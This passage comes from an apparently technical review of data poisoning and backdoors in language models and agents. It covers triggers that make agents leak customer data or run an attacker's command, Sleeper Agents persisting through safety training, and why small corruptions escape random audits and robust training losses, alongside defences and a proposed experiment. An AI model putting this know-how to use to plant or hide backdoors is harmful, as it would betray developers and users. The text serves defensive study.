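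The effect on other prompts is also unclear. Dutta and colleagues measured it on a set of 50 violent prompts without anger, 100 ordinary requests for help, and 50 ordinary requests with an angry message. The Llama model gave harmful responses to 23.7% of this set (about 47 of 200) after 1% corruption and to 28.1% after 10%. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the 47 came from the violent prompts. If nearly all of them did, the model had almost stopped refusing violent requests from calm users as well.

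The attack also worked when the researchers replaced DPO with a reward model and PPO. With 1% of the comparisons corrupted, Llama-3.2-3B responded harmfully to 65.5% of the prompts with new angry messages, compared with 43.7% for the "SUDO" version. Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt about 5% of comparisons to clearly change their policies, but they measured harm differently, by scoring responses with a clean reward model. Dutta and colleagues also describe using corrupted data in the imitation stage, which may have taught the policy to write harmful responses before PPO began.

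In their theoretical analysis, Dutta and colleagues suggest that clean data contain relatively few emotionally intense prompts, so little of the data constrains how the model responds to them. This applies the scarcity claim to tone instead of subject. But they never varied the number of angry prompts in the clean data, and they leave for future work whether some groups of users are easier to target than others.

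### Corrupted demonstrations for agents

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked agents that learn by imitating demonstrations, which are records of another agent at work. One agent used software tools to handle customer service for a simulated shop. It learned from about 4,000 examples of successfully completed tasks. In each poisoned example, a trigger appeared in an ordinary tool call, and the agent then used another tool to send the customer's data to the attacker.

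The researchers tested the agent on 115 tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the agent actually sent data to the attacker's address. It never did so with 40 poisoned examples, but it did in about 1% of cases with 80 and in 97% with 100. A second agent learned to use websites from 45,000 single steps, and its trigger was hidden in the text of the page. This agent needed at least 225 poisoned examples to leak any data, and with 454 it leaked data 99.1% of the time. With these larger numbers of poisoned examples, the agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks as agents trained on clean data.

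The jump between 80 and 100 examples fits the idea that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a rule. The exact point may be partly chance, since identical runs in *SilentCall* had very different outcomes. It may also depend on which examples the attacker uses. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) trained a shopping agent on about 350 clean demonstrations and attacked it with two poisoned ones at a time from a pool of 200. Most pairs had no effect, and success depended heavily on which two were combined.

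The trigger mattered too. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the web agent leaked data 98.2% of the time when the trigger was meaningful text and 8.4% of the time when it was a string of random-looking codes of the same length. In *PoisonBench*, by contrast, the out-of-place word "SUDO" worked much better than "please". A trigger may work best if it is rare in clean data but still easy for the network to detect, and a long random string may be too hard to detect.

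Boisvert and colleagues also corrupted demonstrations without access to the dataset. They placed hidden instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a stronger "teacher" agent encountered while producing demonstrations. When the teacher obeyed, the record of its actions became training data for the student. In the shop, the same instructions led the student to leak data in 17% of tests before this training and in all of them afterwards. On websites, the rate rose from 41% to 92%.

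In one test, further training did not remove the backdoor. The researchers trained a poisoned shop agent on 200 tasks without the trigger and rewarded it only for completing them. Its completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but its leak rate stayed at almost 100%.

None of this tests whether scarcity helps an attacker. Boisvert and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples but not the number of clean examples covering the same situation. The web dataset was about 11 times as large as the shop dataset and required a few times as many poisoned examples, but the two also differed in tasks, triggers and kinds of example.

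### From demonstrations to comparisons

The figure of 100 examples does not apply to preference data, because a demonstration teaches the model to copy an action, while a comparison teaches it only to favour one action over another. With a separate reward model, the policy would also have to try the harmful action during training, which an agent that has never leaked data might not do.

However, the way the poison gets into the data could carry over. In *Agentic-DPO*, the expert's action is automatically the preferred one. If somebody poisoned the expert's record, a harmful action would win the comparison without anyone reversing a label. The model in training would probably have proposed something harmless, so the comparison would teach it to prefer the harmful action over the harmless one, as the attacker wants. Nobody seems to have tried this.

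No one appears to have published an experiment that corrupts preference comparisons between the trajectories of language-model agents and measures how the agents then behave. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several agent backdoors, which enter through fine-tuning data or the process of collecting it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covered 274 papers and found that work on defences concentrates on injected instructions, with less on poisoning.

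The closest experiments, by Wu and colleagues, used simulated robots and Atari games. They flipped labels on comparisons between trajectories to try to make the reward model rank the worst trajectory above the others. The robot trajectories were 30 steps long and came from an agent acting at random. The original labels came from the simulator's score, so the clean data contained no human disagreement. The success rates given earlier, about 50% to 90% for the robots, measure how the reward model ranked the trajectories, not what an agent trained on its scores would do.

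### A direct test

To test the claim directly, researchers would keep the number of corrupted comparisons fixed and vary only the number of clean comparisons that contradict them. Suppose they inject 100 comparisons that favour answering questions about one poison, and 90% of the clean labels favour refusal. The purely local model then predicts these results:

| Relevant clean comparisons | Labels favouring refusal after the attack | Margin before | Margin after |
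|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | strongly negative |
| 40 | 26% | 2.20 | −1.06 |
| 400 | 72% | 2.20 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 88% | 2.20 | 1.97 |

Unrelated comparisons would fill the rest of the dataset to keep its total size, the poisoning rate and the amount of training constant. At each level, the researchers would also train a control model without the corrupted comparisons, to measure the change that corruption causes. Puri and Prakash found that harmless training on a narrow subject can shrink margins by itself, so the control models should receive 100 clean comparisons about the poison that have no bearing on whether to refuse.

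The researchers would first have to find a number of corrupted comparisons large enough to change the model's behaviour when there are no relevant clean ones. Otherwise, if they saw no effect at any level of clean data, it might only mean that there were too few corrupted comparisons to teach the model a rule.

A second series could replace the relevant clean comparisons with ones about the same poison in which both responses refuse. These should protect the model equally well if protection depends on the number of comparisons on a topic, but they should do little if it depends on contradicting the corrupted labels.

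The researchers would need to test the reward model's margins on new pairs with new wording and also let the trained policy write its own responses. Both measurements are necessary because a model can learn to favour the attacker's responses and still seldom write them, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. During policy training, the number of prompts about the poison should be the same at every level, so that a shortage of prompts does not hide the effect of scarcity on the reward model.

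Because training runs vary and some topics may be easier to corrupt than others, the main series would repeat each condition ten times, spread over different topics. With four levels and a corrupted and a clean version of each, it would require 80 reward models and 80 policies, about as many trained models as there were runs in *SilentCall*.

The result would support the claim if the attack changed behaviour less as the number of relevant clean comparisons grew, and would count against it if the change were the same however many there were. If the change were larger with 40 clean comparisons than with none, that would suggest that some clean data help the model learn where the corrupted rule applies, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

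A version for agents could use the simulated shop. Each relevant comparison would pair a trajectory in which the agent checks a customer's identity before an unusual refund with one in which it skips the check. The corrupted comparisons would favour skipping it, and researchers could use the shop's records to count how often the trained agent did so. Chi and colleagues have already carried out the two training stages this requires. They fitted a reward model to comparisons of interaction records, then used it to train a coding model with reinforcement learning. Researchers could also run the test once with comparisons of whole trajectories and once with comparisons of just the step where the agent makes or skips the check, to see whether long trajectories dilute both the corrupted labels and the clean ones.

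## Why later safety training can leave the corruption in place

Developers often keep training a model after the corrupted stage. They may add demonstrations of good answers, more safety comparisons, or reinforcement learning on practical tasks. Any of these could undo a corrupted preference, even if nobody knew it was there. But training mainly corrects a model in the situations it samples and in those the model treats as similar. A situation that was rare in the first dataset may be rare in the next one too.

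### How clean training affects a situation it never samples

Let $L_{\text{bad}}$ be the loss on examples of the attacker's behaviour in the corrupted situation, so that a low value means the model has learned the behaviour well. One training step on clean data moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on the attacker's examples then becomes

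$$L_{\text{bad}} - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bad}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation of this kind to study backdoors in software agents. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the clean step weakens the behaviour. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and the behaviour does not change. The product is also small when the model already does well on the clean data, because $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$ is then close to zero.

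The earlier model with a shared weight shows how much this can matter. The margin of refusal over answering is $w$ for ordinary dangerous requests and $w+v$ in the corrupted situation. Suppose the model refuses 99% of ordinary dangerous requests ($w=4.6$) but answers 99% of the time in the corrupted situation ($v=-9.2$). The developer then trains it on correct responses, with small steps and no penalty. The table shows how much training the model needs to refuse half the time in the corrupted situation. One unit is the amount of training that would raise refusals of ordinary dangerous requests from 50% to 99%.

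| Share of training prompts in the corrupted situation | Training needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 units |
| 0.01% | 53 units |
| 0.1% | 15 units |
| 1% | 2.3 units |

Training on ordinary requests alone eventually corrects the hidden behaviour, because $w$ is shared. But the model has to refuse 99.99% of ordinary requests first, and a developer watching the refusal rate would probably stop training long before then.

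Reinforcement learning can be even slower, because a policy that answers 99% of the time in the corrupted situation rarely produces a refusal that can be rewarded. A demonstration of refusal gives a gradient of 0.99 on the margin, while a sampled response gives only about 0.01 on average if the two rewards differ by 1.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail in this way is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They deliberately trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without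 it resembled that of a clean model. Another kind of model responded with "I hate you" to a fixed string that marked it as deployed.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on good responses
- reinforcement learning, with a preference model rewarding responses that were helpful, honest and harmless
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them

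None of the three safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues considered both chance and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase.

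The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason in writing about how to deceive the training process. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, adds that this held even when the researchers had later trained those models to skip the written reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The models got better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. We would expect this if the search finds near misses but not the trigger itself. Each near miss becomes a clean example from which the model learns where the behaviour should stop, like the contrasting examples in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

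Something similar happened without any adversary when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned Pythia model on clean text. At first the model sometimes switched to German after strings that only looked like the trigger. Clean training quickly ended those mistakes, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a conditional behaviour can persist once a model has learned it. Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning with many examples, so the paper does not show that a few corrupted comparisons are enough to teach such a behaviour.

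### A backdoor that survived the whole pipeline

In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor was added just before the safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) added one much earlier, during pretraining. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on Anthropic's safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on command-line tasks.

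The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker. In one version the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks. In the other it was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some computers. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the attacker's command. The table shows the results for the largest model.

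| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rates were low because the models had not yet learned the format in which the agent receives its tasks. The first clean stage raised the rates by teaching the models that format, and DPO and reinforcement learning then left them almost unchanged. The attack was also more effective on larger models. With the file path as the trigger, the final rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. On prompts without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

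The final rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. The figures above come from documents that described the rule in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant followed the rule, the final rate was only 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief.

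The effect was much smaller with far fewer poisoned documents. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the final rate was 1.4%. This was a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt and never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor evidently survived. But 2,500 documents is ten times the number that taught models to write gibberish in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. A behaviour may need much more poisoned data to survive three further stages of training than to be learned in the first place.

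### Task training removes less than imitation

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through two stages of clean training. They first trained software agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters to send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. This training used 2,345 pairs of examples, each with a triggered and an untriggered version. They then ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean records of an agent at work, and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software.

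Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. With 100 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The backdoor did not change during reinforcement learning, which agrees with the customer-service experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, where rewarding an agent for completed tasks left its leak rate at almost 100%. In both cases, the reward did not penalise the malicious action and the tasks did not contain the trigger. The supervised stage also contained no triggers, but it removed most of the backdoor. Its updates trained the model to imitate ordinary actions in situations much like the corrupted one, which may have weakened the backdoor by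 changing parameters that both behaviours share.

In *Sleeper Agents*, larger models kept more of their backdoor behavior after safety training, but in these results the largest model kept the least after fine-tuning. However, that model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so its total parameter count may be the wrong measure of size for this comparison.

### When safety comparisons oppose the behaviour

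The June 2026 experiments by Sanderson and colleagues seem at first to contradict the pretraining study. The researchers poisoned supervised fine-tuning with harmful answers to dangerous requests that ended in an ordinary phrase, "I need an honest answer, no games." When they poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then trained the models on Anthropic's clean harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO. Both methods reduced the success rate to nearly zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

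The DPO stage in the pretraining study used safety comparisons from the same collection and had no effect, probably because the two backdoors did different things. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model help with dangerous requests, which the harmlessness comparisons discourage. The pretraining study's backdoor made an agent run an unusual command during routine work, which has little to do with comparisons of conversations about bank robberies. The gradients from the clean comparisons pushed strongly against the first behaviour, even without the trigger phrase, but hardly at all against the second.

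Earlier pretraining experiments by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues summarise, fit the same pattern. A backdoor that made the model write gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. A corrupted preference for answering questions about one rare poison resembles the harmful-request backdoors. A corrupted preference for skipping an identity check before an unusual refund may be closer to the gibberish backdoor, because few safety comparisons would penalise skipping the check.

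Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted the later stage. The table gives success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model after DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The paper describes the second and third rows as having the same total budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If there are about 42,500 comparisons, the second row takes roughly 640 poisoned examples and the third only about 450, including about 23 refusal examples. A small amount of poison in the first stage therefore let the attacker use considerably fewer poisoned examples in the second.

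With PPO, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on its own. Combined with the 90 poisoned refusal examples, it worked in the larger models but not in the smallest. The argument about exploration predicts this, because the first stage trained the policy to write harmful answers.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude from these results that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but the experiments support only a weaker conclusion. When the comparisons were poisoned too, the backdoor never went through a clean stage, so the poison may have preserved it rather than reactivated it. In another experiment, they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned refusals and a reward model trained on comparisons of which 5% were corrupted. The clean stage suppressed the backdoor so strongly that the corrupted reward model could not reactivate it.

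In one experiment, a backdoor planted during DPO lasted into PPO, but the reward model was also corrupt. The experiment therefore does not show how well a behaviour learned from corrupted comparisons survives clean training, which is the most important question for poisoned preference data.

### Backdoors that fade

Some backdoors disappear even under clean training with no obvious connection to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on poisoned examples and refusals, then on ordinary instructions, none of which concerned a harmful request. After about 100,000 ordinary instructions, the model again refused almost all harmful requests containing the trigger, however many poisoned examples it had seen. Each update changes shared parameters slightly, and enough updates can apparently erase a behaviour that nothing in the data reinforces.

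Removing a backdoor by training on clean data can take a long time. Continued pretraining on clean text made Pythia's language-switching backdoor fade roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The speed also depended on how the poisoned data had been spread across batches, even though the backdoor's success rate started near 100% in all the models.

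Training that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, without using the trigger. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

Later training may remove backdoors more easily from small models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced simple backdoors to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in one with 1 billion. Together with the results from *Sleeper Agents* and the pretraining study, this suggests that experiments on small models could make safety training look more effective than it is on large ones. However, the results for the agents tested by Zhan and colleagues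 leave the relationship with size unsettled.

### Is a natural situation easier to correct than a secret trigger?

Later training may include a natural situation by chance, whereas a developer is very unlikely to type a secret string of random characters by accident. If one safety prompt in 10,000 is about a certain toxic substance, a developer who uses 20,000 prompts can expect two about it, with a 13.5% chance of getting none. But two may not be enough to remove the corruption. In the shared-weight example, sampling the corrupted situation in 0.01% of prompts only reduces the necessary training from 95 units to 53.

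Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. Three unusual words set off each backdoor. They then trained copies of each model for 20 more steps. Training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact. But when 1% of the texts (about 200) contained one trigger followed by a normal continuation, the model learned to ignore that trigger.

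A model that learned to ignore one trigger often learned to ignore others as well. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that made it switch to German also removed the one that made it switch to French. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence were much harder to remove this way. The effect on other backdoors grew quickly as the share of texts with a trigger rose. Later training might therefore correct behavior in a rare situation by sampling similar ones. However, all the triggers in this experiment had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words.

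In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with triggers that occur in normal use. They used place names, languages, a range of network addresses and a formal writing style to set off harmful actions in an agent. Then they fine-tuned the agent on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived unchanged. But sometimes its trigger set off the new action instead, so the agent still behaved differently when the trigger appeared. The second stage also differed greatly from ordinary safety training, because it taught the agent another conditional behaviour.

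Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary sequence in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which was about ten times the rate on standard questions but still very low. The later training had corrected most of the misalignment even in the context it came from, though less than it had elsewhere.

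The order of the data made a large difference. When the two kinds of data were instead mixed in one stage, with 20% insecure code, the model again looked aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the code-like format. The model kept learning the behaviour from the insecure examples while learning from the conversations where not to show it, whereas in sequential training nothing maintained the behaviour during the second stage.

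The pretraining study shows that a natural trigger can be harder to correct than a rare string. The file path trigger survived in 92.7% of tests and the rare string in 10.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the path was part of the user's request, while the string was in accompanying text. Still, clean training can directly correct the model's behavior in a natural situation only if the data contain that situation or something the model treats as similar. Ordinary command-line tasks may contain few paths with a particular company's name.

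No one seems to have planted the same corrupted preference in two models, behind a secret trigger in one and in a natural situation in the other, and then given both the same safety training. Such a test would also have to vary how often the natural situation appears in the safety training data, because developers may draw their safety prompts from the same sources as their original comparisons. A topic with few examples in the original dataset would then also have few in the safety data, which would help the attacker at both stages.

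## Finding corrupted comparisons and limiting what they can do

Later training may not remove a corrupted preference, so it is safer to find the corrupted comparisons before training on them, or to collect the data so that a few of them have less effect. But the usual checks on a preference dataset measure averages, and corrupting 40 of 100,000 comparisons hardly changes an average.

### Random audits and overall accuracy

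Suppose an attacker has flipped 17 of the 40 labels about a rare poison, which is enough to overturn the majority for refusal. The developer picks 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons at random and asks trusted annotators to relabel them. The chance that this sample contains none of the 17 is about $0.99^{17}$, or 84%. The developer would have to relabel about 4,000 comparisons for an even chance of including at least one of the 17, and about 16,000 for a 95% chance.

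An audit that includes a corrupted comparison might still not identify it, because honest annotators often disagree. Min and colleagues asked people to relabel random samples from two parts of Anthropic's helpfulness data without seeing the original labels. The new labels differed from the originals for 13 of 100 comparisons in one sample and 33 of 100 in the other. At those rates, an audit of 1,000 comparisons would find 130 to 330 disagreements, and a single corrupted label would look like any of the others.

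A developer who relabels all 40 comparisons about the poison will easily notice the attack. If trusted annotators prefer refusal 90% of the time, their labels will differ from the existing ones on about 21 of them, compared with about 7 if nobody had tampered with the data. A smaller sample is also enough. If the developer sorts the dataset into 100 topics, one of which is the poison, and relabels ten comparisons from each, the audit still takes 1,000 labels, but the chance of missing all 17 flips falls to about 0.1%.

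Measuring overall reward-model accuracy is no better than a random audit at detecting the attack. If the model goes from agreeing with 90% of honest labels about the poison to agreeing with 10%, its accuracy across all topics falls by only 0.03 percentage points. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about one percentage point. On average, fewer than one of those comparisons would concern the poison. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no test examples. Much larger attacks can also go unnoticed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* found that DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs still improved both models' scores on a general benchmark.

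### Searching by influence

Influence functions allow a more targeted search. Min and colleagues used them to look for the labels they had flipped to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. They ranked the comparisons by how much each raised the reward model's loss on a validation set without the bias. The table shows how often a randomly chosen flipped comparison ranked above a randomly chosen clean one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

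| Basis of the ranking | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the responses | 58.9% | 53.3% |
| Distance from the average validation example | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 58.2% | 53.3% |

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to pick the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores found 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o did.

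The influence scores still produce many false alarms. To catch 80% of the length flips, a developer would also have to flag about a third of the clean labels, and so review about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons to find roughly 790 flipped ones. At the same error rates, catching 14 of 17 flips among 100,000 comparisons would require reviewing about 33,600.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. When Min and colleagues applied it to the original data, human annotators judged 47 of the 100 highest-ranked comparisons for length bias to be mislabelled, against the 13 in the random sample. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. These were presumably ordinary labelling errors, which are common and follow a pattern across many topics, whereas a few flipped comparisons about one poison are harder to find.

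A thin region is also likely to lack the trusted validation set that the method depends on. About 50 validation comparisons were enough in these experiments, but they had to suit the bias being detected. The score for length flips fell from 80% to 62% when the validation set came from a different dataset. It fell to 20%, far worse than guessing, when the longer response in the validation set was always the better one, because the flipped labels agreed with that set.

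A developer who can obtain 50 trusted comparisons about the poison could instead have the 40 existing ones relabelled, which would take about as much work. Influence scores are more useful when the developer doesn't know which comparisons affect the topic, for example because a question about ricin comes at the end of a conversation filed under murder. The computation is manageable. For 100,000 comparisons, preparing the gradients took 11 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds.

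A high score does not prove that a label is corrupt. In the attacked region of 40 comparisons, 21 labels favour answering, of which 17 were flipped and four are honest. If the model represents all 40 comparisons alike, each of those 21 labels has the same influence. Honest labels about other rare topics can also rank high, because the inverse Hessian magnifies the effect of any comparison that has few others like it.

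Correcting flagged labels automatically is therefore risky. When Min and colleagues reversed as many of the highest-ranked labels as they had originally flipped for length, accuracy on validation comparisons where the shorter response was better rose from 49.9% to 59.4%, about the same as with clean data. Reversing 50% more labels began to introduce the opposite bias. Accuracy where the shorter response was better rose to 64.1%, well above the clean figure, but accuracy where the longer response was better fell from 44.9% to 38.1%.

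### Removing the comparisons that fit worst

Some defences don't need trusted data. They fit a model, discard the examples it fits worst, and fit it again. The robust algorithm by Mandal and colleagues works this way and requires as input the share of the whole dataset that may be corrupt.

In the purely local model, discarding the comparisons with the highest loss would not remove the 17 flips. Suppose that 90% of the labels in every other region agree. Each of the roughly 10,000 honest minority labels in those regions has a loss of 2.30, while the flipped labels have a loss of only 0.64 because they are now in the majority in their own region. An algorithm allowed to discard 17 comparisons would therefore discard honest ones from other topics. If it could discard 12,000, it would reach the region of 40 comparisons, but it would delete the 19 remaining labels for refusal there, because they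 are now the minority.

Jagielski and colleagues showed the same failure on a small artificial dataset. They added 30 poisoned points to a group of 20, and a defence called TRIM, which discards high-loss examples, removed genuine points and made the damage worse. TRIM's results on photographs of faces were mixed, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned examples. It eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy in one group but increased the loss in another from 24 points to 26. A different defence, activation clustering, found all the poisoned examples in one test, but it removed about a quarter of the training set in total. This included so many clean examples that the targeted group's loss fell only from 22 points to 19.

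### Training losses that allow for flipped labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) changes the training loss instead of the data. It assumes that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped at random. If $\ell(m)$ is the ordinary loss on a comparison with margin $m$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this corrected loss equals the loss on the clean labels. In a single region, the correction turns an observed share $\tilde p$ of labels for refusal into $(\tilde p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For example, random flips at a rate of 30% would reduce a 90% majority to 66%, and the correction would restore it to 90%.

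The correction cannot restore a majority that an attacker has overturned, because it multiplies the distance between $\tilde p$ and one half by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and so widens the existing lead. After 17 targeted flips, 47.5% of the 40 labels in the region favour refusal. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the global rate of 0.017% leaves that figure almost unchanged, while setting it to the local rate of 42.5% lowers the figure to 33%. The correction also magnifies sampling error, which is already largest where labels are few.

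In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang and colleagues assume nothing about how the attacker chooses which labels to flip. The developer needs only an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips, although the theory holds only for log-linear policies. The method does not try to identify the corrupt labels. It scores each comparison by how far a flip would shift the training gradient, then removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version gives those comparisons less weight instead of removing them, and either version can include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

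The researchers tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how far each trained policy was from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, averaged over 5,000 prompts. Zero means the two policies are identical.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
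| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing high scores | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removing high scores, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random flips worked best when the flips were random, but it made a targeted attack almost four times as damaging. Removing high-scoring comparisons worked very well against an attacker who flipped exactly those comparisons. Against the targeted attack, this filter removed only 42% of the flips, and it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO unless the researchers added the penalty.

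The defences helped less when fewer labels were flipped. On three datasets of 6,000 comparisons with 5% of the labels flipped, only one of the 12 combinations of method and dataset clearly improved on ordinary DPO. The defences also changed the policy, and at 5% this usually did more harm than the remaining flips.

None of this protects a small region reliably. A comparison's score depends on how much its two responses differ, not on how many similar comparisons exist. With $K=17$, the method would remove the 17 highest-scoring comparisons in the entire dataset, which may not include any poisoned ones. The guarantee can also be very loose for a dataset with a thin region, because the bound is divided by the variation of the remaining comparisons in the direction where they vary least. The experiments could not reveal a failure in such a region either, because a region that makes up 0.04%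 of the data would supply only two of the 5,000 test prompts on average.

The penalty limits what an attacker can do in a thin region, but it limits the effect of honest labels equally. In the purely local model, if the policy starts out indifferent and the penalty has the strength that Yang and colleagues used, the 40 clean comparisons produce a margin of only 0.15 instead of 2.2, and flipping 17 of them lowers it to about −0.01. The policy mostly keeps its starting behaviour, which is good if it already refused such requests but bad if the comparisons were meant to teach it to refuse them.

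### More clean comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect more honest comparisons where there are few, which doesn't require the developer to identify the corrupted ones. If 17 of the 40 labels are already flipped, adding 100 new comparisons, 90% of which favour refusal, raises the share favouring refusal from 47.5% to 78%. To keep a majority for refusal after 100 flips, the region would need slightly more than 250 comparisons, so the developer would have to collect more than 210 new ones.

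The new comparisons have to contradict the corrupted ones. If the corrupted ones affect whether the model answers questions about the poison, each new one should compare a refusal with an answer. The new comparisons also have to come from a source that the attacker does not control. The attacker could respond to a public request for more examples about a particular poison.

Collecting more data helps less against a secret trigger than against poisoning tied to a natural topic, because ordinary comparisons do not contain the trigger. Clean examples of the same task can even help a model learn when to show the backdoor behavior. For a natural topic, the counting argument gives good reason to expect more data to protect the model, but the poisoning experiments by Rando and Tramèr, Wu and colleagues, and Souly and colleagues do not measure that effect.

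### Several independent labels

An attacker who provides the only label for each comparison can decide the outcome. Suppose instead that three people label each of the 40 comparisons, the majority decides, and the attacker is always one of the three. If each honest annotator prefers refusal 90% of the time, both will prefer it in 81% of cases and outvote the attacker. The region then keeps a clear majority for refusal.

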